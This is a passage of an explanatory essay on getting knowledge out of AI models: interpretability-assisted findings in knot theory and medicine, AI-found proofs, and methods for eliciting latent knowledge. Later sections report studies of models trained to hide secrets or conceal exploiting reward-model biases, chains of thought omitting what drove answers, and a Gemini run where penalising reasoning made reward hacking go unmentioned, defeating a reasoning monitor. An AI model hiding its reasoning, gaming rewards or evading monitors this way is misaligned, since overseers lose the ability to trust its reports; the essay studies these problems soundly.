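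Davies and colleagues trained a network to predict the signature from the geometric invariants. It was right about 78 percent of the time, far more often than chance, so the signature had to be related to the geometric invariants. They used attribution, which measures how strongly a network's output responds to small changes in each input. Three inputs mattered much more than the rest, and a network given only those three did about as well. These three, a real number λ and the real and imaginary parts of a complex number μ, describe the geometry close to the knot. The mathematicians combined them into a new quantity, the slope, defined as the real part of λ/μ, and noticed that it was usually close to twice the signature.

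Their first conjecture was that the gap between the two is limited by the knot's volume. It fitted large collections of knots, but they then constructed counterexamples. The version they proved has an additional term:

|2σ(K) − slope(K)| ≤ c × vol(K) / inj(K)³

Here c is a fixed constant and inj(K) is the injectivity radius, which is small when the space around the knot contains a very short loop.

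The theorem would be true even if attribution had misdescribed the network, so this is extraction *using* networks in Zhou's sense. The network narrowed a list of candidate invariants to three, and people defined the slope, found the counterexamples and wrote the proof.

Even that part may not have required deep learning. Ernest Davis argued in *Deep Learning and Mathematical Intuition* (2021) that a conventional statistical analysis would probably have been enough. *KAN* (2024) later supported this with a network that had about 200 adjustable numbers, compared with about 300,000 in the original, and predicted the signature correctly about 82 percent of the time. A relation that such a small model can capture might well have shown up in ordinary plots. But mathematicians had not found it that way, and the original network gave them a reason to look.

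### DNA fragments and Alzheimer's disease

Medical findings can't be proved like theorems, so they have to be confirmed in new patients. In January 2026, Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of AI models, published *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers*. It describes an attempt to extract a medical finding from Pleiades, a model built by Goodfire's partner Prima Mente.

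Prima Mente trained Pleiades, a 7-billion-parameter model, on human DNA sequences, including short pieces of DNA that dying cells release into the blood. The sequences also recorded methylation, the small chemical tags on DNA that help control genes. Prima Mente then trained a classifier for Alzheimer's disease on the model's activations, using blood from 81 people in an Oxford study, about half of whom had the disease.

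Goodfire wanted to know what the Alzheimer's classifier relied on. Probes could accurately read both methylation and DNA fragment length from the last layer of Pleiades, but they couldn't show whether the classifier used either. Goodfire therefore trained a sparse autoencoder on that layer and used attribution to rank its features. Nine features accounted for most of the classifier's performance, and all nine closely tracked fragment length. This was surprising because earlier research had linked Alzheimer's disease to methylation.

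The length of a DNA fragment can reflect what happened inside a cell. DNA winds around protein spools, with about 147 base pairs (the paired units of DNA) on each spool and a short linking section between spools. Fragments of about 167 base pairs are therefore common, and shorter ones may indicate that the packaging has been disturbed. Goodfire also reports that Pleiades represents length along a curve whose shape changes near 147 and 167, which might mean the model distinguishes those lengths more finely. But Goodfire describes 167 as a point of minimum curvature in one passage and as a peak in another, so this evidence is hard to assess.

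Goodfire next built a model that people could read. Goodfire calculated seven measures of fragment length for each of 354 regions of the genome, or 2,478 candidates in total. These included the average length and the share of fragments too short to cover a spool. It then selected measures on each of 100 resampled versions of the training data and kept the 11 that were chosen at least 90 times. The final model is a logistic regression, which converts a weighted sum of those 11 measures into a probability of disease.

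Goodfire tested the model on 25 people from another study, OPTIMA, and scored it by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the chance that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen person with the disease than to a randomly chosen person without it. Suppose three patients score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and two healthy people score 0.5 and 0.2. The patient has the higher score in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1. Goodfire put methylation, and estimates of which cell types the DNA came from, through the same selection procedure:

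| Measurements used | AUROC on the 25 outside people | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56 to 0.95 |
| Methylation | 0.55 | 0.29 to 0.79 |
| Cell type of origin | 0.54 | 0.31 to 0.78 |
| All three | 0.84 | 0.66 to 0.97 |

Fragment length probably carries some information about who had the disease, although the lower end of its interval is barely above chance. The evidence that it works better than methylation is weaker, because their intervals overlap widely and Goodfire reports no test of the difference.

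Nobody can calculate the recovered advantage either, because Goodfire gives no AUROC for the full classifier on the same 25 people. GEN, a biotechnology news outlet, reports that Pleiades detected early Alzheimer's and Parkinson's disease with an 89 percent success rate, rising to 97 percent when combined with protein markers. These figures can't replace the missing AUROC, because success rate is a different measure and they cover two diseases. Goodfire also doesn't report how often the 11-measure model agrees with the classifier, so its fidelity is unknown.

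### Disease, artefact or old news

Goodfire states the main limitation, which is that the analysis identifies what drives the model's predictions, and this could be the disease or something about how researchers collected the data. According to the review *Circulating Cell-free DNA Fragmentomics Detection and Beyond*, the choice of blood tube, the centrifuge settings and the laboratory preparation can all distort fragment length. Eating can also affect it. In one study of healthy people, the share of short fragments rose within 30 minutes of a meal, and the trend had reversed two hours later. If patients and healthy volunteers tended to give blood at different times of day, fragment length could distinguish the two groups even if it had no connection to Alzheimer's disease.

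Goodfire tried to reduce such effects by using each person's ranking of regions instead of the raw lengths. The outside test also helps, since an artefact would have to occur in both studies to produce the result. However, OPTIMA is also an Oxford project, so the two studies may not be fully independent. When Goodfire tested the model that combined all three kinds of measurement on data from people with Parkinson's disease, it scored 0.51, so the signal is unlikely to be a general sign of brain disease. This check can't rule out an artefact of the Alzheimer's studies, because such an artefact would also have disappeared in the Parkinson's data.

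The idea was less new than the title suggests. The same review cites a 2020 conference report by Santamaria and colleagues, who found that people with Alzheimer's had less DNA in fragments of about 166 and 500 base pairs than healthy older people. But *Advancing Personalized Medicine in Alzheimer's Disease* compared 35 patients with 35 controls and found almost the same median length, 167 and 165 base pairs (p = 0.451). That result doesn't contradict Goodfire's, because lengths can shift in particular regions of the genome without changing the overall median. The newest part of Goodfire's finding is its choice of regions and measures, and so far it has been tested on only those 25 people.

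As with the knots, a simpler analysis might have found the same thing. Cancer researchers already study fragment length, and anyone who thought of trying it for Alzheimer's could have compared it with methylation in these 81 people without Pleiades. Goodfire said in January that validation in larger groups was under way, but no results appear to have been published since. GEN reports a study at 15 UK sites, but it tests Pleiades as an aid to diagnosis, and fragment length alone could fail even if the model succeeds.

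### Thousands of candidate markers

Goodfire followed up one lead. In *Glyph*, Holland, Kumar and colleagues (November 2026) automated the search, using records from 41,628 patients who had had abdominal CT scans. Existing models had turned each patient's scans, radiology reports and laboratory results into embeddings, lists of numbers that summarise the input. Sparse autoencoders split these embeddings into 4,285 features. For patients at one site, the researchers tested whether each feature predicted any of 141 diagnoses made one to four years after the scan.

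That required 604,185 tests. At the usual 5 percent threshold, about 30,000 would pass by chance, so Holland and colleagues divided the threshold by the number of tests. Even then, 4,463 associations involving 397 features passed. They checked these associations, at a less strict threshold, in patients whose records had not been used to find them. About 69 percent held up in a separate group from the first site, and 74 percent at a second site. At a third site, in another state, 55 percent of the associations based on scans and reports held up. This is a much stronger check than 25 people can provide, although the same team carried it out.

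Doctors already knew many of the associations. For example, a feature that indicates cirrhosis in radiology reports predicted liver cancer in all four patient groups. An increase of one standard deviation in the feature multiplied the odds of cancer by 1.6 to 2.6. The same feature predicted 39 of the 141 diagnoses, so the total of 4,463 is far larger than the number of separate findings.

Recovering known risks shows that the method works. The best candidates for new knowledge are the high-risk features that radiologists' reports did not consistently mention, which were nearly half of those found in the scans. Radiologists may overlook some of these features, but they may notice others and consider them too minor to write down.

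Holland and colleagues also compared Glyph with markers that an AI agent had collected from 342,647 medical papers. For each outcome, they took the ten best of each kind at the first site and tested them on the other patients. Glyph's associations held up 64.8 percent of the time and the published ones 41.2 percent. The comparison probably favours Glyph, because the researchers chose the 141 diagnoses for being easy to predict from the embeddings. Combining ten Glyph features with the published markers improved AUROC by 3.3 percent in outside data, which is a fairer sign of added value.

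The 4,285 features together kept most of the embeddings' predictive performance, so Glyph may lose less of its models' advantage than TREPAN's trees lost on protein coding. But nobody can understand thousands of features at once.

All of these results are associations. Some features responded to tubes, drains and the after-effects of surgery, which are signs that a person is already ill. When the researchers adjusted for measured signs of general illness, many associations weakened, and only four features remained linked to a broad range of diseases. Differences between people that weren't recorded could still explain the remaining links.

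### Explaining the model or the world

In *From Observation to Insight*, Posner, Lei and Schölkopf (2026) turn this problem into a general objection, writing that interpretability "is about interpreting the *model*, not the *world*". A network trained to predict an outcome can rely on anything that improves its predictions, whether or not it causes the outcome. One of their examples is a falling barometer, which precedes a storm without causing it. If a network forecasts storms from barometer readings, a perfectly faithful extraction will return a rule about barometers that is true and useful for forecasting but doesn't explain what causes storms.

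Their evidence comes from several fields. Autoencoders trained on protein models have recovered binding sites and other structures that biologists already knew about. For models of gene activity, they cite the earlier study of attention, which, like Kendiukhov's work, found little about which genes control which. They also cite evidence that these models don't yet beat simpler ones at predicting the effects of disturbing a gene, so extraction has no predictive advantage to explain. Their starkest example is the transformer that predicted orbits without learning Newton's law.

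Posner and colleagues conclude that training has to encourage explanatory structure, and that researchers cannot simply extract it afterward. They propose "mechanistic world models", built from reusable mechanisms, each with some variables and a rule for how they change. This is a design for future systems, and its advantages have yet to be demonstrated. Their examples show that predictive models often lack explanatory structure, but not that they always do. Liu and colleagues' later orbit models learned to represent forces from prediction alone, so a model trained only to predict can contain something worth extracting.

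Goodfire answers this kind of objection by saying that interpretability is useful for "hypothesis triage", which means helping scientists choose which ideas to test first. On this view, an extracted description only has to lead to good experiments more often than other ways of choosing them would, even if it isn't true of the world or completely faithful to the model.

Researchers can test that claim by counting successes. Glyph's comparison with published markers is a rough test of this kind, and the result favoured Glyph, subject to the reservation about how the researchers chose the diagnoses. Goodfire has reported one lead, which is too few to establish a success rate. A proper test would also count the leads that failed, including unpublished ones.

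How much the objection matters depends on what people want to do with a finding. A blood test for Alzheimer's disease can be useful even if it doesn't measure a cause, as long as the association holds in the patients who will take the test. But a drug has to act on a cause, so if short DNA fragments are only a by-product of dying cells, changing their length would not help the patient.

### Proofs found by AI

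People can also get new knowledge from a model without examining its weights or activations, by having it produce a result in a form that others can check. The strongest examples are in mathematics, and in 2026 they included results on two famous problems.

A counterexample found with the AI model Fable shows that the Jacobian conjecture, which dates from 1939, is false in three or more dimensions. The conjecture states that if a polynomial map's Jacobian determinant is a constant other than zero, another polynomial map reverses it. For example, the map that sends (x, y) to (x + y², y) is reversed by the one that sends (u, v) to (u − v², v). Its determinant, which measures how much the map stretches small areas, is 1 everywhere. The mathematician Terence Tao examines the counterexample in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (July 2026).

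Verifying a counterexample takes two calculations. The first confirms that the determinant is constant, and the second confirms that the map sends two different points to the same place, so it has no inverse. Tao noted that this counterexample is extremely quick to verify but highly unlikely to be found by brute force. Anyone who does the calculations can be sure that the conjecture is false without knowing why such a map exists or how to find another.

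The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed, is an even clearer example of certainty without understanding. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found the proof with the company's model Claude and released it on November 20, 2026, according to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* in the newsletter Understanding AI (November 2026). *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Zvi Mowshowitz, November 2026) quotes Alpöge as saying that he guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". The proof was 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct a day after its release, following several independent checks (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, November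 2026).

A person reading one line per second without a break would need about 197 days to finish that proof. Michael Rubinstein, an outside mathematician, reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026) that computer checks confirmed both this proof and a 76,000-line version posted on November 25, which would take about 21 hours to read at the same rate. The shorter version made the theorem no more certain, but it is far more practical for mathematicians to study. To trust either version, people only had to understand the statement at the top, because Lean can't check whether that statement matches what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis.

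By contrast, anyone can read Goodfire's 11-measure model in a minute, but nobody knows whether it is right. The knot theorem is both readable and certain because people wrote the proof. To meet Michie's criterion, the Riemann proof would have to teach mathematicians something they can use elsewhere, and they have had only a few weeks to find out whether it does.

Researchers didn't need to read a network's internals to get results like these. Few fields outside mathematics have a check as easy and decisive as Lean. A model could produce an equally clear hypothesis about Alzheimer's disease, but researchers would still need new patients, and probably years, to test it. This method also works only on what a model outputs, so it can't reveal latent knowledge.

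## Facts a model represents but does not report

To find latent knowledge, researchers often train a second program to report what a model represents internally. They can train and test that program only on questions whose answers they already know.

### Two reporters with the same training score

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates the problem with an imaginary vault, where an AI system controls the defences that protect a diamond. One part of the system, the predictor, predicts what the vault's camera would show if a given series of actions were taken. People watch the predicted video and approve plans that leave the diamond in view. But the video could look just as good if a plan swapped the diamond for a fake or tampered with the camera. To predict that video accurately, the predictor would have to represent the swap or the tampering in some form.

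Researchers could add a reporter, which uses the predictor's internal state to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" They would train it on cases simple enough for people to be sure of the answer and hope it also answered honestly in harder ones. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that this training could produce. A direct translator converts what the predictor represents into human terms. For example, if the predictor represents what is at every point in space, the translator finds the diamond's position and checks whether it is inside the vault. A human simulator answers with what a person would believe after watching the video.

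Here is how each would answer the question about the diamond in four cases:

| What happens | What the video shows | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody breaks in | The diamond | Yes | Yes |
| A thief carries the diamond out | An empty stand | No | No |
| A thief takes it and clumsily tapes a photo over the lens | An obvious photo | No | No |
| The system's plan replaces it with a perfect copy | What looks like the diamond | No | Yes |

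People can label the first three cases correctly, and both reporters get all three right, so training on those cases gives no reason to expect the translator rather than the simulator. Adding the last case would favor the simulator, because people would mislabel it "yes". The simulator would then match all four labels and the translator only three.

In the vault example, fidelity means agreement with what the predictor represents, and nobody has the correct answers for the case that matters most. A human simulator could score 100 percent on every available test and still give a false report about the perfect copy.

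### Searching for truth without labels

One way to avoid copying human mistakes is to use no human labels. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022) introduced contrast-consistent search, which looks for a direction in a model's activations that behaves as truth should. It pairs each yes-or-no question with both answers and records the activations for each version. A probe turns these into two probabilities, p⁺ that "yes" is true and p⁻ that "no" is true. Training adjusts the probe to minimise the average of:

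loss = (p⁺ + p⁻ − 1)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The squared sum is small when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should if exactly one answer is true. The other term rewards confidence. Without it, the probe could output 0.5 for everything. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give a loss of 0.01, while two probabilities of 0.5 give 0.25.

In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved that arbitrary features can satisfy the same constraints as truth. For example, a probe could assign probability 1 to "yes" and 0 to "no" for every question that mentions money, and the reverse for every other question. Its loss would be zero, even though its output doesn't depend on which answers are true. In their experiments, methods of this kind seemed to find whichever feature was most prominent. They also expected future methods to have trouble distinguishing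 a model's knowledge from that of a character it is simulating. The human simulator is an example of that problem.

The situation had not improved much by 2026. In *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues tested contrast-consistent search and several alternatives, including probes trained on easy labelled questions and applied to harder ones. When the task was to judge whether political statements were true, most methods sorted the statements by political leaning instead. On a mixture of mathematics solutions and political opinions, they were often at least as confident about the opinions as about the solutions. One method classified every politically liberal answer as correct. Combining methods sometimes helped, but nothing the researchers tried worked reliably.

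Canavan and colleagues could detect these failures because they had labels. They warn that failures would go undetected in the uses people most want, such as detecting when an AI system breaks the law in ways people would not notice.

### Training a model to describe activations

Instead of probing for one property at a time, researchers have trained language models to answer open-ended questions about another model's activations. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, developed such readers from an earlier method called LatentQA. The reader starts as a copy of the model under study, the target. Researchers run the target on some text and record an activation vector, v. They then put a question to the reader and add v to the reader's own activations, h, at a placeholder in the question:

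new h = h + |h| × v / |v|

Here |h| and |v| are the lengths of the vectors. The scaling makes the added vector as long as h, so activations from different layers have a similar influence.

Karvonen and colleagues trained their readers on about a million examples with known answers. These included questions about the instructions the target had received, yes-or-no questions about a text, and questions about which words came just before or after the recorded activations. The important test was whether the readers could then report things that were not in the text.

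Natural language autoencoders, which Anthropic introduced in May 2026, do not require questions with known answers. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes training two copies of the target model together. One writes a description of an activation, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training reinforces descriptions that allow a closer reconstruction. After training, the reconstructions accounted for 60 to 80 percent of the variation in the activations.

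A false description can score well on reconstruction, which is a kind of fidelity score. Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that a sentence can contain enough information to identify an activation while wrongly explaining what the activation does. Before the reconstruction stage, the describing model normally learns to imitate Claude's guesses about what a model would be thinking as it read a text. In *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, Zhang and Turner (2026) had Claude write false guesses instead. The resulting system accounted for 68 percent of the variation in the activations, compared with 70 percent for a normal one, although 99.3 percent of its claims were implausible.

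This may be partly because even the false descriptions usually quoted the last word of the text correctly, which helps reconstruction a great deal. But the normal system was not much more truthful, and the plausible share of its claims fell from 21 percent to 7.6 percent during reconstruction training. Zhang and Turner used a small model and relatively little data. For the much larger Claude Opus 4.6, they cite Anthropic's figures of 64 percent for claims about a text's theme and 24 percent for claims about details.

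Descriptions full of false claims can still be useful. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, examined four systems that Anthropic had released for open models. In each, the source text contradicted or failed to support more than three-quarters of the claims. But a second language model that saw only the descriptions could pick the text's true continuation from ten candidates at least 96 percent of the time. In one example, the text gave a performer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell. The description correctly conveyed that the text was revealing a real name, but gave the name as Kristopher Ellis, then as two other names.

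Lek and colleagues found that confabulation rose as reconstruction improved, and they propose a different training signal that limits the increase. They could count the false claims because the claims were about a text anyone can read, but nobody can check claims about what the model represents as true in the same way.

### Whether the reader knows more than the text

A correct description may also come from something other than the target's knowledge. The reader could reconstruct the original text from the activations and answer from that, which researchers call text inversion, or it could use its own general knowledge. If the text mentions the United States and the question is about the country's currency, any capable language model can answer "dollar" without learning anything about the target.

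In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) tested whether methods that describe a model's activations in words reveal privileged information, meaning information that people can get by inspecting the model's internal state but not by prompting it. On six kinds of factual question, a LatentQA reader for Llama 3 averaged 64 percent when given the activations. The same language model also averaged 64 percent when given only the text and the question. For Ministral, the average was higher with the text alone, at 68 percent compared with 61 percent with activations.

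To remove the reader's advantage, Li and colleagues trained targets on biographies of invented people. They then gave each target a person's name and asked a reader about that person's country, favourite food and four other attributes. When the attributes were invented too, the readers scored zero on all six. Another version used real foods and countries but shuffled them so that a name no longer predicted the answers. The readers' answers matched the original, stereotypical attributes better than the ones the target had learned.

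In the reverse experiment, they taught the invented facts to the reader but not to the target. A faithful reader should have scored zero, because the target had not learned the facts. The LatentQA reader averaged about 27 percent, compared with about 24 percent in a separate test where both models had learned them. Its score therefore gave almost no indication of whether the target had learned the facts. Such a reader resembles the human simulator, because it reports what a well-informed person would conclude from the text.

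Karvonen and colleagues' readers did better on their own version of the shuffled test. For open models, they answered about 14 percent of questions correctly, compared with about 5 percent for untrained readers. For Claude Haiku 3.5, they answered 35 percent correctly. The readers had never learned these facts, so some of the information probably came from the activations. But the open models answered more than 80 percent of such questions correctly when asked directly, so the readers missed most of what those models could state.

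Text inversion remains a problem on harder tasks. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* (2026) reports that the released readers often gave answers too vague to be wrong, and confidently made things up when pressed for specifics. It attributes many of their apparent successes to text inversion. In *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026), Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues responded by changing the training questions. They split a model's written reasoning in two, gave the reader activations from the earlier part, and asked questions about the later part that could not easily be answered from the earlier text alone. This and other changes raised the score on their tests from 0.24 to 0.44, where 0 is chance, but the readers still hallucinated frequently.

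### Planting a secret to find

Researchers can know the correct answer in advance if they train the secret into the model themselves. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained three families of models to use a piece of information while denying that they had it. One family gave replies suited to a user of a particular gender but denied knowing the user's gender. Another played a version of Taboo, giving hints about a secret word without ever saying it. A separate language model then acted as an auditor and tried to discover each secret.

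In the best techniques overall, the researchers supplied the start of a message, such as "The secret is", and let the model complete it, without using the model's internals. Karvonen and colleagues later tested their readers on the same models. The readers found the secret word 21 percent of the time, compared with 4 percent for the best earlier method that used the models' internals. For models following a hidden instruction, the figures were 59 and 52 percent. The readers matched or beat the best prompting method on two of the three tasks.

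Asking repeatedly and keeping only consistent answers makes them more reliable, but it discards many correct ones. Bauer and colleagues' reader named the secret word correctly 46.6 percent of the time. When they took ten answers and kept only cases where at least eight agreed, 94.3 percent were correct, but only 19.4 percent of the cases remained. Out of 1,000 cases, this rule keeps about 183 correct answers and 11 wrong ones, and discards about 283 correct ones. It also cannot catch a mistake that the reader makes every time. Such mistakes are possible, since *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes readers with blind spots for particular concepts after fine-tuning.

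Natural language autoencoders can also find secret words, even when they were trained before the model learned the secret. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) applied them unchanged to 12 Taboo models, and their descriptions contained the secret word at 14 to 27 percent of positions in the text. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) used autoencoders to describe the difference between each Taboo model's activations and the original model's, which revealed the word for most of the models. But this requires a copy of the model from before it learned the secret, which researchers may not have for something a model picked up during ordinary training.

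Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied a model with a more complicated secret, a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 trained on documents about a fictional Oxford study. The study listed 52 biases in reward models, the programs that score a language model's replies during training. Further training taught the Claude model to exploit 47 of these biases and conceal that it was doing so. AI agents then investigated the cause of its odd behavior, such as adding chocolate to recipes. Agents with a natural language autoencoder could identify the underlying cause without seeing any training data. Earlier tools had not reliably allowed this, and sparse autoencoders did not reliably help the agents.

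The result depended on the layer used. Systems trained on a later layer mentioned individual biases but not reward models. The describing model had also started as a copy of the altered target, so its own weights contained the fictional study. This can help an auditor, who learns the secret either way. But the experiment does not pass Li and colleagues' test, because the description could have come from the describing model's weights instead of the activations.

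### From planted secrets to natural ones

Planted secrets may be unusually easy to find. Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026), in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, note that planted behaviour can be confined to a small part of a model and easy to detect for reasons unrelated to the technique under test. To reduce this problem, Karvonen and colleagues used models whose training also included ordinary conversations, but they accept that real training changes a model in many more ways. An auditor in these experiments also knows that a secret exists and roughly what form it takes. People already have words for these secrets, whereas the vault's predictor might represent things that, like some of AlphaZero's concepts, have no simple human equivalent.

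Casademunt and colleagues studied a case closer to real use, in which the concealment came from the models' developer rather than the researchers. The Qwen3 models learned facts about topics such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests in ordinary training, but their Chinese developer trained them to censor those topics. The test had 90 questions and more than 1,500 facts that a truthful answer might include.

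Several simple techniques made the model's answers more truthful, but no technique eliminated false ones. These included having the model continue a plain text instead of answering in a chat, showing it examples of truthful answers, and training it further to be honest about unrelated subjects. When asked to judge whether its own replies were false, a censored model did nearly as well as an uncensored one. Probes trained on unrelated true and false statements were about as accurate and took less compute.

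Probes trained on other subjects worked on facts nobody had planted, which is encouraging. But the researchers favoured questions that the models sometimes answered truthfully. Those truthful answers are good evidence that the models had the knowledge, but selecting for them probably also made the knowledge easier to extract. Another language model, GPT-4.1-mini, supplied the answer key, so the test covered only facts already known outside the censored models and could not distinguish a direct translator from a human simulator.

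Fidelity is still the right goal here, but all these scores come from questions that someone could already answer, which is where people least need a reader. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also asked whether Claude Opus 4.6 privately represents that it is being tested, a question with no known answer. They could not observe the model's belief, so they predicted how the descriptions should change as that belief became more or less likely.

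The predictions mostly held. On 10 of 16 evaluations, the descriptions mentioned testing in more than 5 percent of transcripts, and on 7 of those 10 the model never mentioned it in its own words. In ordinary coding sessions, the rate was 4 percent. Making the prompts more realistic lowered the rate or left it unchanged. Pushing the activations towards or away from the idea of being tested changed the rate in the expected direction.

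This is stronger evidence than a low loss on unlabelled data, because the predictions could have failed. However, a reader that detected only whether the text looked like a test would also distinguish evaluations from ordinary use and respond to more realistic prompts. Results from changing the activations directly are harder to explain that way, but the change puts the idea into the model. They therefore show that the reader can detect the idea when it is present, not that the model already had it. The reader can also miss an idea that is present. In a test of whether the model would resort to blackmail, the reader's descriptions revealed awareness of testing less often than the model's own words did, apparently because the researchers sampled only 50 tokens from each long response.

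## How to tell extraction from confabulation

A tool that reads a model's activations may correctly report the model's secret because it found the secret there or because it guessed. Checking whether the report is correct therefore doesn't always show which happened. The same doubt applies to extracted rules and to a model's explanations of its own answers.

### Where an explanation comes from

An explanation of a model's behaviour is confabulated if its author made it up to fit the behaviour instead of deriving it from whatever produced the behaviour. A confabulated explanation can still be true. Suppose a spectator watches a chess program give up a knight and guesses that the aim was to expose the opposing king. The guess may be right, but the spectator would have said the same thing if the program had chosen the move for some other reason, so the guess is no evidence about the program.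 Most tests for confabulation therefore change something about the model or its input and check whether the explanation still fits.

Whether a description is a confabulation can depend on what people claim it describes. An honest simplification leaves things out, but what remains comes from the model. TREPAN's 15-question trees are honest simplifications of which answers a network gives, and their fidelity scores measure how much is missing. Presenting the same tree as an account of how the network reaches those answers would be confabulation, because TREPAN does not examine the network's internals.

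An artefact comes from the analyst's method. Kolen's spinning wheel seemed to have a grammar because the observer had divided the circle into regions. Nobody made up a story to fit the wheel, and a second observer using the same regions would have found the same grammar, which makes an artefact look objective. Changing the method can expose an artefact, and a longer description can repair a simplification, but neither necessarily exposes a confabulation.

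People confabulate about themselves. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, reviewed evidence that people may have little or no direct access to their higher mental processes. In one experiment, shoppers comparing four identical pairs of nylon stockings in a row chose the far-right pair almost four times as often as the far-left pair. None mentioned position as a reason, and nearly all denied its influence when asked. Nisbett and Wilson proposed that people explain their behaviour by judging what would plausibly cause it. On this view, they will often be right when the real cause is obvious. Psychologists have since debated how far the conclusion applies to people who think aloud during a task rather than explain themselves afterwards.

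### Models' accounts of their own answers

Language models can explain themselves in both ways. In their 2025 circuit study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, Lindsey and colleagues found that the model's after-the-fact explanation of how it added 36 and 59 did not match the computation they had traced. The model used two parallel routes. One estimated the sum, and the other worked out that it must end in 5, because 6 + 9 does. Together these gave 95. When the researchers asked how it had got the answer, the model described the schoolbook method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens.

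The model's explanation correctly describes a way to add, but not the way the model added. This is probably because the model learned to explain addition from people's written explanations, and learned to do addition separately, as training adjusted its weights until its answers were right.

Reasoning models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This is closer to thinking aloud, and the written steps can affect the answer. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) tested whether this reasoning mentions what drove the answer. The researchers added hints to multiple-choice questions, so when a hint changed the model's answer, they knew the cause. In those cases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 percent.

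*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) ran a similar test on 12 open-weight models. Hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases, and the models acknowledged them between 39.7 and 89.9 percent of the time, depending on the model. Model family and training method predicted the rate better than size did. The rate also varied with the kind of hint. It was only 35.5 percent for hints that appealed to consistency, and 53.9 percent for hints about the answer a user favoured.

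These rates are higher than the 2025 ones, but they don't show that models now acknowledge hints more often, partly because the rate depends on how acknowledgment is classified. Young reports that three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 points apart. For hints about the user's opinion, two of the methods agreed barely more often than they would by chance.

A keyword search found acknowledgments of the hint in about 87.5 percent of the models' reasoning but only 28.6 percent of their final answers. Young suggests that the models recognise a hint's influence and then suppress it. A simpler possibility is that final answers are short and leave out most of the reasoning. Either way, a person who reads only the answer will usually not learn of the hint's influence.

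Omissions can also follow a pattern. Young cites a study by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1, tested on 445 logic puzzles, reported harmful hints 94.6 percent of the time and helpful ones less than 2 percent. If researchers had tested only harmful hints, the model would have seemed to disclose almost all hints.

### Penalising what a model writes

Training can widen the gap between what a model does and what it writes. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the task as intended) accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well.

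Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), reports that terms related to hacking became 61 percent less frequent in the model's reasoning during the run, while signs of hacking in its solutions became 26 percent more frequent. The share of hacks that the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent.

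If the number of hacks also rose by 26 percent, then every 1,000 hacks at the start became 1,260 by the end, and the number not mentioned in the reasoning rose from 112 to about 459. The number mentioned fell from 888 to about 801, so someone who monitored only the reasoning would have concluded that cheating had fallen by about 10 percent.

In a similar run in which the reasoning was no longer visible to the training process, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which supports Google's conclusion that the penalty caused the drop. The run was small and not part of any production model, so the size of the effect may differ elsewhere. Google cites the result as one reason it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

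A penalty can have a similar effect even if it isn't about cheating. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* describes training open models on tasks where they could cheat. In some runs, the researchers also penalised the model for moving too far from the original model's outputs, a common way to keep training stable. Those models learned to cheat while their reasoning described genuine attempts to solve the task. The penalty may have preserved the original model's way of writing but not the behaviour that went with it.

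### Predicting answers to altered questions

Even an incomplete explanation may help people predict what a model will do. One way to measure this is to show a reader a question, the model's answer and a slightly altered question, then ask how the model will answer the altered one. The reader predicts once without the model's explanation and once with it. The share of missing accuracy that the explanation supplies is:

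gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

Suppose a bank uses a model to decide on loans. After seeing one application and the decision on it, a reader correctly predicts 78 percent of the model's decisions on altered applications, or 82 percent if the reader also sees the model's explanation. Most of that accuracy doesn't depend on the explanation, which supplies only 4 of the 22 points the reader would otherwise miss. The gain is 4/22, or about 18 percent.

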